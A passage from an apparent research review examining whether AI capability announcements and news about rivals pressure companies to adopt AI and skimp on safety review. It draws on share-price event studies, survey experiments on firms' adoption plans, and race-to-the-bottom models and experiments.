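Several pieces of news coincided on 23 February too. OpenAI announced that four large consulting firms would help sell and install its platform for AI agents (Oreskovic, 2026, *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment*, *Fortune*). IBM competes with some of those firms for consulting work. A research company's scenario of an AI-driven recession in 2028 was also circulating. The capability was not entirely new, since IBM already sold AI tools for modernising COBOL and in August 2025 Anthropic had held a webinar on updating banks' old systems. Investors may have learned less about the technology than about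 Anthropic's intention to compete for this work.

Good news can also coincide. Shares in Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, rose by more than 20% on 27 August 2026 (Stenlund, 2026, *Dömdes ut som dinosaurier*), just after it reported a strong quarter and an expanded partnership with Anthropic. Its revenue was 11% higher than a year earlier but barely above analysts' forecasts. The partnership may therefore have contributed a good deal to the rise, though we cannot tell how much from a single day's share price.

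The most dramatic days are also a misleading sample, because journalists write mostly about announcements that make share prices fall sharply. Suppose a researcher follows 500 companies through 65 model releases, and each company's shares fall by more than 10% on one trading day in a thousand, for any reason. There are 32,500 combinations of company and release, so about 32 such falls would happen on release days even if the releases had no effect. A researcher who looked only at those falls could wrongly conclude that AI releases cause large drops in share prices.

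The falls on 3 February are unlikely to be due to chance alone, because the share prices of many companies selling similar services fell together and traders named the plug-ins as the cause. But other announcements aimed just as directly at a large company have had much less effect. In November 2026 Anthropic launched spreadsheet, whiteboard and data dashboard tools that compete with Microsoft's office software. Microsoft's shares fell by about 2%, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026).

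### Studies of many firms and many releases

Early evidence suggests that shares in companies more exposed to generative AI outperformed those in less exposed companies after ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) measured exposure by estimating how much of the work done by each company's workforce generative AI could do. A portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after the release. A later version of the paper (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) put the gain at 0.44% a day. Each side of the portfolio contained a fifth of the companies, according to *AI and Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

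Investors seem to have seen AI in 2022 as a way for companies to cut costs or get more from their staff, and in February 2026 as a competitor to what some companies sell. The same capability can do both, so an announcement does not move all exposed companies' shares in the same direction. A rising share price may encourage adoption, because investors are rewarding the company for an opportunity its managers have not yet used.

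Gong examined the COBOL episode and two other Anthropic-related events in early 2026. His sample had 31 companies: eight that sell services for old computer systems, including IBM and Accenture; sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems; and seven software and infrastructure companies for comparison. He used the average return of those seven as the market return in the formula. The table gives the average cumulative abnormal returns around 24 February, the date he chose for the COBOL event.

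| Event window | Service vendors | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
| [0, +1], or 24–25 February | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| [−1, +1], or 23–25 February | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| [−3, +3] | −7.63% | −4.80% |

Adding one day, Monday 23 February, changes the vendors' result from −0.92% to −6.39%, so almost all of the effect comes from that day. IBM is one of only eight vendors, and its fall accounts for roughly 1.7 percentage points of the average. Accenture, another of the eight, was among the consulting firms in OpenAI's announcement that day.

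Gong's comparison companies include Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow, whose shares investors had been selling because of AI. If the COBOL post hurt them too, his method understates the effect on the other groups. In a regression comparing the companies, the vendors did worse by 2.62 percentage points, with a t-statistic of −1.95, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company's exposure to old systems, measured by how often its filings used words such as "mainframe", had no clear effect. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

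The banks and insurers matter most for the claim about safety review because they would deploy the AI. Gong reasoned that cheaper modernisation could benefit them, yet their shares fell as well. Investors may have feared the cost and disruption of replacing old systems, or they may have avoided banks because of the recession scenario. Either way, the fall does not show that investors were punishing banks for adopting AI slowly.

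A much larger study depends less on any single day. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) examined 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026, and 36 by other developers. They tracked the growth of AI use with data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models, and ranked American companies by how closely their shares had moved with that growth in the previous 13 weeks. For each release, they subtracted the return of the lowest-ranked fifth from that of the highest-ranked fifth.

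The next table gives the average gap from the release day to five trading days later, with t-statistics in brackets. Each row removes more of the return that investors could have expected for other reasons. The three-factor model adjusts for differences between large and small companies and between cheap and expensive shares. The five-factor model also adjusts for profitability and investment. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

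| Adjustment | 29 releases by the five leading developers | 36 releases by others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market model | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Three factors | 0.73% (1.37) | 0.43% (1.37) |
| Five factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The effect of the leading developers' releases is significant at the usual 5% level before adjustment and after adjustment with the market model. It is not significant with three or five factors, and with momentum added it is significant only at the looser 10% level. The estimates are positive in every case, so the releases may well have had an effect, but the evidence for one is not firm. Releases by other developers had no significant effect at the 5% level after any of the adjustments.

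Borri and colleagues also found that the gap began to open before the release date. Investors may have anticipated the releases, or developers may have released models while AI-related shares were already rising. When the researchers excluded all weeks containing a release by a leading developer, the highest-ranked companies still outperformed the lowest-ranked by 0.34% a week, so much of the revaluation happened without a major release. The gap could reflect gains by the highest-ranked companies or losses by the lowest-ranked, and only losses would resemble the pressure that IBM faced.

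Releases often come so close together that their event windows, the days over which a study measures price changes, overlap. OpenAI and Google, for example, released models on consecutive days in May 2024. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) handles such cases with a regression in which several releases can affect the same trading day. This avoids attributing the whole day's price movement to each release, but it cannot remove the effects of other news.

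### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two releases by Chinese developers show how much the market reaction depends on what investors think they have learned. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the January 2025 release of R1, the model that spread through Chinese hospitals, with Moonshot AI's July 2026 release of Kimi K3. Both models came close to the best in the world. R1 was far cheaper to use than its closest rival, while Kimi K3 was priced more like other leading models.

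| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese developer | not available | −17.1% |

After R1, investors worried that developers would need fewer chips, and after Kimi K3, they sold shares in Chinese developers that competed with it directly. The heaviest losses were inside the AI industry both times, so these episodes are weak evidence about pressure on banks or insurers. The hospitals that deployed R1 were not responding to a fall in their own share prices.

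The choice of dates affects what an event study finds. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after users had tried the model and outside analysts had examined it. A study that covered only the release day and the next day would have missed the fall. It would also have missed the plunge that came two trading days after Anthropic released its plug-ins on a Friday.

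Taboga warns against treating his figures as causal effects. Both windows coincided with earnings season, and the July window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. He did not adjust for overall market movements, and he notes that other news could have made the declines smaller as well as larger.

### Do investors reward companies for adopting AI?

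When a company announces that it is using AI, its share price appears, on average, to change little or fall slightly, even though managers might hope for a rise if investors punish companies that seem threatened by AI.

*Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) studied 526 AI-related announcements by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index from 2015 to 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, a small but statistically significant loss, equal to about €18 million for a company worth €10 billion. The reaction was less negative when a company named a specific AI technology, worked with an AI specialist, or made the announcement after the release of ChatGPT. Mentioning European AI regulation made no significant difference.

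British results are similar. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti, 2025) examined 138 announcements made between 2019 and 2023 by 53 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. The average return on the day of the announcement was +0.114%, not statistically different from zero. Early adopters suffered significant losses, which Kurter and Bhatti see as tentative evidence that companies do better when they let others adopt AI first.

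The effect also depends on the industry. Pietrzak's *A trillion dollars race* studied American companies that mentioned ChatGPT in their filings between January and May 2023. Information technology companies consistently benefited, while financial and energy companies faced greater risks.

These results weaken one version of the claim, that managers rush to adopt AI because doing so immediately raises their company's share price. They are more consistent with managers seeking other benefits, such as the reputation and higher pay that Wang found among companies linked to fashionable technologies. Because investors prefer specific plans, a manager might even benefit from taking time to prepare one.

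But these average results may not apply to announcements made under pressure. Most of these companies were not responding to a 13% fall the day before, and both samples end by 2024. A company might also announce an AI project to avoid the loss it would suffer by staying silent. Its shares would then barely move, even if the announcement worked. To detect this effect, researchers would need to compare the company with a similar one that stayed silent after the same shock.

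### Talking about AI more than using it

Companies can also respond to pressure with *AI washing*, which means overstating their use of AI or their investment in it. Competition could encourage this, because managers do not want to seem outdated. It could also encourage the opposite, *AI hushing*, because describing AI investments in detail helps rivals.

Ju (2026), in *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?*, tested which of these effects was stronger. Ju sorted companies into ten ranked groups relative to their peers, first by how much they said about their past AI investments and then by how much they had actually invested, measured with data on employees with AI skills. Each company's score was its disclosure rank minus its investment rank, so a company in the eighth group for disclosure and the third for investment would score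 +5, a sign of overstatement. A negative score would mean that the company had invested more than its disclosures suggested.

Ju found that companies under more technological pressure from their peers were more likely to overstate their AI investment. The effect was stronger where managers had reason to avoid appearing to lag in technology, and weaker where disclosure could reveal valuable secrets. An earlier account of the research, *Caught up in the AI rat race*, reported no effect when concern about secrets was high. To better test whether pressure caused the overstatement, Ju used AI breakthroughs as sudden increases in pressure that individual companies had not chosen. This is unusually direct evidence on how companies respond to technological advances, but a breakthrough in Ju's data need not be a developer's public announcement.

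Companies that exaggerated their claims about AI attracted more capital and appeared temporarily overvalued, but their operating results and AI innovation were no better than those of peers that reported accurately. Investors who bet against the companies that exaggerated most earned abnormal returns over the next one to two years.

Ju's measure compares ranks, so it would not detect overstatement that was equally common at every company. It also relies on counting skilled employees, which works better for companies that build AI than for those that buy it. A bank that gives all its staff a licensed model may need few AI specialists, so it could be wrongly classified as exaggerating its use of AI.

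Companies' filings also contain more and more discussion of AI that does not describe its use. For *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) searched about 33,000 filings by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 between 2017 and 2025 and found 26,279 passages about AI. A language model classified the passages, and Karasan corrected the estimates using 1,000 passages checked by hand. A passage counted as operational use only if it described a particular purpose for which the company was already using AI, such as directing customers' requests.

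Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of passages about AI per filing rose 6.3-fold, while the number describing operational use rose 3.3-fold, so the operational share fell from 25.76% to 13.45%. Most of the additional text was general or unclear rather than about plans or trials.

Reports of real use increased, but other discussion of AI increased faster, which Karasan calls dilution. The filings do not show that companies talked about AI instead of using it, because warnings to shareholders about AI's risks are not empty talk and a company may use AI without describing it. Karasan also did not check whether the reported uses were real.

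### What a price fall shows about managers' decisions

A fall in a company's share price after an announcement can show that investors expect lower profits or see greater risk, and comparing companies can show which ones worry investors most. A fall does not show that managers agree with investors. IBM's managers publicly disagreed the day after its shares fell. Asianet Newsable reported the company's response that new AI tools do not solve the engineering problem of running critical systems at scale, which IBM could say without any new deployment.

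A company that deploys more AI after its share price falls may have planned to do so before the fall. In November 2025, Thomson Reuters told investors that it expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in each of 2025 and 2026, according to Marchese. Two days after the February fall, it reported a 5% rise in quarterly revenue and raised its dividend by 10%, Li wrote for Reuters. If the company launched a new AI product later that year, a researcher would need to know whether the fall had brought the launch forward.

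Many deployers, such as public hospitals, government departments and privately owned companies, have no publicly traded shares. Their managers may still worry when they read about IBM's losses, but no event study can measure that. Among listed companies, the worst falls in February were among sellers of information, software and services. Those companies had reason to improve their own products quickly, which differs from the pressure on a customer deciding whether to buy an AI system.

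A company can relieve pressure by talking about AI without putting any system into use, and then there is no safety review to shorten. It can also create pressure later if it promises shareholders a launch date before the review begins. Neither Ju nor Karasan examined whether companies that talked about AI later hurried to make their statements true.

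## Does learning what rivals do make a firm adopt AI?

In an experiment in twelve euro-area countries, firms planned to invest more in AI after learning that they had underestimated how many of their domestic rivals had invested in it. An earlier experiment in Italy found that similar information made firms more likely to plan to use robots but had no clear effect on their plans for AI. Both experiments concern the third link of the chain, the decision to adopt. They are stronger evidence than surveys in which managers report feeling pressure, because the researchers chose at random which firms to inform.

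### How the experiments isolate beliefs

An *information treatment* can separate the influence of rivals from other causes of adoption, such as news that every firm has read. Researchers change the beliefs of some firms, chosen at random, and then compare their plans with those of the other firms. In *The Innovation Race* (2025), Cullen, Faia and colleagues built such a treatment into the Bank of Italy's annual survey of non-financial firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,000 firms took part between February and May 2025, in five steps:

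1. Each firm said whether it already used robots, predictive AI (which makes forecasts from data) or generative AI (which produces text, images or code).
2. It guessed what share of firms of similar size in its sector used AI, robots or both.
3. A random half of the firms read the actual share, which the researchers had calculated from the previous year's survey.
4. All the firms forecast what the share would be by 2027.
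5. All the firms said whether they planned to use each technology themselves by 2027.

The researchers chose at random which firms saw the figure, so the two halves should have been alike in other ways. They were very similar on the characteristics the researchers checked. For example, 23.1% of the uninformed firms and 23.3% of the informed ones already used robots. If the informed firms then made more ambitious plans, the most likely reason is that the figure had changed their beliefs about their rivals.

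### Robots but not AI in Italy

Of the firms that did not see the figure for their rivals' use of AI and robots, 93% underestimated it by at least 2.5 percentage points, and the average guess was 24.6 points too low. Seeing the figure raised the share of rivals that firms expected to use these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

| Technology | Uninformed firms planning to use it by 2027 | Difference among informed firms |
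|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points |

Only the difference for robots is statistically significant. The two AI estimates are close to zero but imprecise. Their 90% confidence intervals extend up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, so the effect on AI plans could be about as large as the effect on robot plans.

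Cullen and colleagues also estimated how much a firm's plans change for each point of change in its forecast, using the fact that the figure was bigger news to some firms than to others. For each point by which a firm had underestimated its rivals, seeing the figure raised its forecast by 0.339 points and its chance of planning to use robots by 0.242 points. The researchers estimate that a one-point rise in the forecast raises that chance by 0.704 points, which is close to the ratio of the two effects. The equivalent estimates for predictive and generative AI are 0.020 and 0.066, and neither is significantly different from zero.

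Suppose a factory thinks that 15% of similar firms use AI or robots, then reads that the share is 40%. Firms in the experiment gave the new figure a weight of about 0.26 and their own guess a weight of 0.74, so the factory's estimate rises by 6.5 points, to 0.26 × 40 + 0.74 × 15 = 21.5%. Firms also expected adoption to keep growing, and each extra point in their estimate of current use raised their forecast for 2027 by 1.47 points. The factory's forecast therefore rises by 6.5 × 1.47, or about 9.6 points. Each extra point in the forecast raises its chance of planning to use robots by 0.704 points, so that chance rises by about 6.7 points. Among 1,000 such factories, about 67 more would plan to use robots. With the coefficient for generative AI, the increase would be only about six factories.

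These responses could build on each other, because each firm that adopts gives its rivals another reason to do so. If every firm saw its rivals' new plans and responded at the same rate, a 10-point rise in expected adoption would lead to a further 7 points, then 5, and eventually about 24 in total. The real effect would probably be much smaller, since firms that underestimate their rivals by 25 points are evidently not following their plans closely.

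One weakness of the experiment is that about 95% of the firms could correct their first guess after reading the right answer, and some seem to have done so. The researchers therefore used the uninformed firms' answers to predict what each firm had first guessed. This makes the coefficient of 0.704 less certain, but it does not affect the comparison of plans in the table. Some informed firms may also have exaggerated their plans because they thought the Bank of Italy wanted them to adopt, though it is unclear why they would have done this for robots and not for AI.

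### AI spending in the euro area

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a similar experiment about AI alone in late 2025. It was part of a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission, and 3,316 firms answered all the main questions. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in its own country and then in Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies in the European Union. The researchers told a random half of the firms both actual shares. All the firms then forecast the shares for the next twelve months and said what percentage of their own investment they expected to spend on AI.

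On average, the firms had underestimated domestic rivals' AI investment by 14 points and foreign rivals' by 7 points. The informed firms expected to devote 10.13% of their investment to AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33% expected by the uninformed firms.

Every informed firm heard both figures, so the researchers separated their effects by looking at how wrong each firm had been about each one. A firm that had guessed the foreign share correctly but the domestic share far too low learned something new only about its domestic rivals. For each percentage point increase in the share of domestic rivals that a firm expected to invest in AI, the firm planned to devote 0.570 percentage points more of its own investment to AI. The estimate for foreign rivals was −0.224, which is not significantly different from zero.

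For example, a firm with a yearly investment budget of €1 million might plan to spend €83,000 on AI. If new information raises its forecast for domestic rivals from 25% to 30%, the estimate implies that the firm will raise AI's share of the budget by 5 × 0.570 = 2.85 percentage points, or €28,500.

Hearing the two figures raised the firms' forecast for foreign rivals by 3.3 points, so they had not simply ignored the foreign figure. But that change did not lead them to spend more. The result was similar in the nine smaller countries, where Germany, France and Italy all counted as foreign. A Portuguese manufacturer may therefore feel more pressure from other Portuguese manufacturers than from all of German industry.

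### Why the results on AI differ

In the Italian experiment, firms said whether they would use AI, and in the euro-area experiment, they said how much they would spend on it. Neither experiment found a clear effect on whether firms would use AI, but the euro-area experiment found a clear effect on how much they would spend. When Baumann and colleagues tested whether firms planned to spend anything at all, the estimate was positive (0.544) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. About three-quarters of the uninformed firms already planned to spend something, which left little room for an increase.

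That effect came mainly from firms that were already using AI. Among them, hearing the true figures raised the AI share of planned investment by an additional 0.175 points for each extra point by which a firm had underestimated its domestic rivals. Among firms that did not use AI, the increase was only 0.022 points and not statistically significant. The experiment could not test whether non-users would respond if they raised their forecasts for domestic rivals, because learning how far they had underestimated those rivals barely changed their forecasts.

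Adoption rates would not reflect extra spending by firms that already use AI, just as they do not reflect growth among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers. A safety review done at purchase might miss that spending too.

The information also differed, because the Italian firms read a single figure for AI and robots combined, and a factory manager may have thought mainly of robots. Firms in the euro-area survey were often smaller, and more than half employed fewer than 15 people. The second experiment took place at least six months later, when AI use was growing fast.

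Cullen and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the Italian firms responded more strongly on robots than on AI. More firms already planned to use AI than robots, so fewer were left to persuade. Robots are also a more established technology, and firms that have them tend to use them extensively, while many firms are only experimenting with AI. Learning that a competitor runs its production line with robots may seem more urgent than learning that it is trying out a chatbot. Because the two experiments differed in so many ways, we cannot tell which difference mattered most.

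### Fear of falling behind, or learning from others

A firm may adopt AI after its rivals do because it fears losing customers to them. It may also treat their choices as evidence that the technology works, as in an informational cascade. Fear of losing customers gives a firm a reason to rush safety review even if it doubts that the system is ready. A firm that is learning from its rivals has become more confident in the system, but could still test it at its own pace.

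Whether firms fear their rivals or learn from them, they should adopt more AI when they hear that their rivals have. In both cases they should respond less to foreign firms, which are usually less direct competitors and work in less similar conditions. To tell the two motives apart, both research teams compared markets with different amounts of competition. A monopolist has no rival to fear but can still learn from firms elsewhere, so if fear is the main motive, the response should be stronger in markets that are not dominated by a few large firms.

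| Type of market | Effect on robot plans, Italy | Effect on AI spending, euro area |
|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated | 0.567 | 0.803 |
| More concentrated | 0.734 | 0.418 |

In the euro area, firms responded more strongly where competition was greater, as they would if they feared falling behind. In Italy, however, they responded more strongly where competition was weaker, which suggests that learning played some part. But the difference in Italy is not statistically significant, and the difference in the euro area is smaller than its margin of error. The euro-area estimate for less concentrated markets is especially unreliable because the information changed those firms' beliefs too little for its effect on their plans to be measured well.

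UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* nevertheless describes fear of falling behind as a strong motive in the Italian experiment, partly because firms with high profit margins responded most. But such firms usually face less competition, so their response is better evidence of learning than of fear.

A German experiment was designed to separate information about AI from information about rivals. Its registered plan, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), divided about 6,000 firms into three equal groups. One group received no information, another read about studies in which generative AI had raised productivity, and the third read how many firms in their own industry had adopted AI. Firms in the second group could therefore learn about the technology without learning anything about their rivals.

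Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reports that both kinds of information raised firms' estimates of how much AI could increase productivity. Firms that read about their industry therefore learned something about the technology. Those already using AI also cut their prices, which looks more like a response to competition. But firms that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business, which is hard to explain if they mainly feared falling behind.

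### From plans to actions and to safety review

The Italian and euro-area experiments measured plans, which firms may abandon when they see the cost or fail to raise the money. The German experiment also checked on firms a year later. Firms whose beliefs about AI's productivity had risen because of the information were more likely to have adopted AI, if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This is better evidence that information can change what firms do, but it concerns beliefs about AI's productivity and does not isolate the effect of learning about rivals.

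Follow-up data could show whether the other firms carried out their plans. The Italian team's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), describes plans to survey firms again after about twelve months and to link their responses to administrative records such as employment data. The team registered this plan after analysing the first answers, so only the later results can count as tests announced in advance. The euro-area team registered its experiment beforehand, but its entry in a public register of trials (AEA RCT Registry, *Innovation Across Borders*) says it was unclear whether a follow-up would be possible.

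The information in these experiments also differed greatly from a capability announcement, because firms were given statistics from a survey run by a central bank or research institute with no product to sell. Even so, the Italian and euro-area firms gave the new figures only about a quarter to a third of the weight in their revised estimates. They might give less weight to a developer's publicity, or more if it came with an impressive demonstration. A developer's announcement of how many manufacturers use its product is closer to the information in these experiments than an announcement of a high test score. A domestic competitor's announcement that it has adopted AI is also closer, though it is about one firm and not a whole industry.

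The Italian and euro-area samples covered only non-financial firms, so the results may not apply to banks and insurers. They also may not apply to public hospitals, which compete less directly for customers.

Neither experiment measured safety review. An Italian firm that decided in spring 2025 to use robots by 2027 could have had more than a year to test them. A firm that raised its AI budget from 8% to 10% of investment might have spent some of the extra money on testing. The experiments support the claim that news about rivals can change plans to adopt technology, but they don't show whether firms then review it less carefully.

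### When accurate information adds pressure

Most of these firms had underestimated their rivals' use of AI, so learning the truth gave them a reason to do more. This suggests that, for most of them, the pressure to deploy AI does not come from exaggerated beliefs about rivals. In the euro area, however, the small minority of firms that had overestimated their domestic rivals planned to spend less on AI after learning the truth.

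Both research teams suggest that governments could speed up adoption cheaply by telling firms how many of their rivals already use new technologies. Such a campaign might do little harm where safety reviews are already thorough, but elsewhere it could lead firms to deploy more systems that nobody has properly tested, even if every figure in it were true.

How far firms underestimate their rivals also depends on what counts as adoption. The Italian figure included firms that used AI or robots only experimentally and firms that only planned to introduce them by the end of 2024. About 28% of firms in the Bank of Italy's survey used AI in 2025, but the Italian share was 8.2% in a European Union survey that included smaller firms. Some of the euro-area figures came from very small groups. Larger Finnish construction firms, for example, were told that 75% of firms like theirs had invested in AI,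 based on answers from eight firms.

The wording of a statistic could therefore strongly affect how much pressure firms feel to adopt AI. In the euro-area survey, 70% of firms used AI at least occasionally, but only 9% used it significantly. A manager whose firm is still running its first trial would probably feel far behind after hearing the 70% figure, but much less so after hearing the 9% figure.

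## Does falling behind make people take more risk?

In theory, competition can lead firms to skip safety checks they would all prefer to do. Scientists work faster and produce poorer results when they expect a rival. There is weaker evidence that falling behind in itself makes people take more risk. The experiments on firms' adoption plans covered only the decision to adopt. The models and studies in this section address whether people then give up safety for speed, though none includes observations of a deployer reviewing an AI system.

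### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

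Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and *e* is 1. The leader's capability is 1.5 and the other team's is 1.2. The other team could drop all its precautions and score 1.2, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay in front, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the other team's capability were only 0.4, the leader could take every precaution and still win. In this model, then, the danger arises when a rival is close enough to make the leader cut precautions, and a team that has fallen far behind adds no risk.

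Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
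| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they then gain little by cutting corners. In the first row, lowering safety from 1 to 0.99 raises a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. It also causes a disaster in 1% of the races the team would have won anyway. Those are half of all races, so the loss is also half a percentage point and cancels the gain. A team that knows it is weak has more to gain from cutting corners, because it will probably lose otherwise.

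Real organisations know something about their own abilities, so a capability announcement moves them from the second column of the table towards the third. This increases the danger when enmity is high and reduces it when teams mind less about losing (the second row).

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption by adding luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate they call *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 20. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety sharply. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky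 than private knowledge in this model unless decisiveness is high.

Deployers probably face less decisive races than developers. An insurer that launches an AI claims service two months after its rival may lose some customers, but it will rarely lose the whole market. So accurate news about rivals might make deployers safer on average. Exaggerated news is more worrying, because a firm that overestimates its rival may give up safety to beat a rival that is already behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

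In theory, falling behind leads to more risk-taking only under some conditions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a leading state and a laggard that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard close behind a very hostile leader takes that risk, but a weak laggard, or one whose rival is only moderately hostile, holds back until it has caught up.

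### Two insurers that both skip review

A smaller example, with invented figures, is closer to the decision a deployer faces. Two insurers are each about to launch an AI system that settles claims, and each can review its system or skip the review and launch sooner. If they launch together, each gains £5 million. If one launches first, it gains £9 million and the other gains £1 million. A reviewed system never fails, but an unreviewed one has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost its owner £10 million, so skipping the review costs £2 million on average.

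| One insurer's expected gain | Its rival reviews | Its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It reviews | £5 million | £1 million |
| It skips | £9m − £2m = £7 million | £5m − £2m = £3 million |

An insurer earns £2 million more by skipping the review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and earn £3 million each, although each would have earned £5 million if both had carried out the review. Promising to carry out reviews would not help unless someone could enforce the promise, since each insurer would gain by breaking it.

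Both insurers will review their systems if a failure would cost them enough. Skipping review brings in an extra £4 million of business in either column, so an insurer will skip it as long as it expects failures to cost less than that. With a 20% chance of failure, the break-even cost is £20 million. If a court or regulator makes a failure cost £25 million, the expected cost is £5 million, which is more than the insurer gains by skipping.

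But liability discourages an insurer from skipping the review only if the insurer has to pay for the losses and its managers foresee them. If a failure does £25 million of damage and policyholders bear £15 million of it, the insurer loses only the original £10 million, so it skips the review. Even if it has to pay the full £25 million, it skips the review if its managers wrongly believe that the chance of failure is 5%, because they then expect to lose only £1.25 million.

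In this version, news about the rival makes no difference, because an insurer skips review whatever the rival does. The news does matter if the advantage of going first is smaller. Suppose the first insurer to launch gains £6.5 million instead of £9 million, because some of the customers who leave the slower one go elsewhere. If the rival reviews, an insurer now earns £4.5 million by skipping and £5 million by reviewing. If the rival skips, the insurer still earns £3 million by skipping and £1 million by reviewing. Each insurer therefore earns more by making the same choice as its rival.

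An insurer in this position should skip its review once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will skip. If the rival's announcement raises that estimate from 10% to 30%, the insurer abandons its review, even though it has learned nothing new about its own system. If it could see that the rival had carried out a full review, it would carry out its own.

### The AI race experiment

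Many AI experts believe that races are dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. These estimates are opinions, mainly about developers and states.

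For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. They then saw each other's choice and position. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

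If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit in that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

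Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and neither held. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
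| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. About 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the difference may not be due to the risk alone. Unsafe was also a reasonable choice at a maximum risk of 10%. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 9 + 50 = 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe would each expect (18 + 50) × 0.9 = 61.2 units. At a maximum risk of 60%, players who always chose Unsafe would each expect only 27.2 units, which is when the race resembles the two insurers' trap.

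After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. For players who had themselves just chosen Safe and were in an average position in the race, the coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64 in the fullest versions of the analysis, which is an odds ratio of 1.8 to 1.9. If such a player had an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the opponent, the chance would be about 65% after an Unsafe one.

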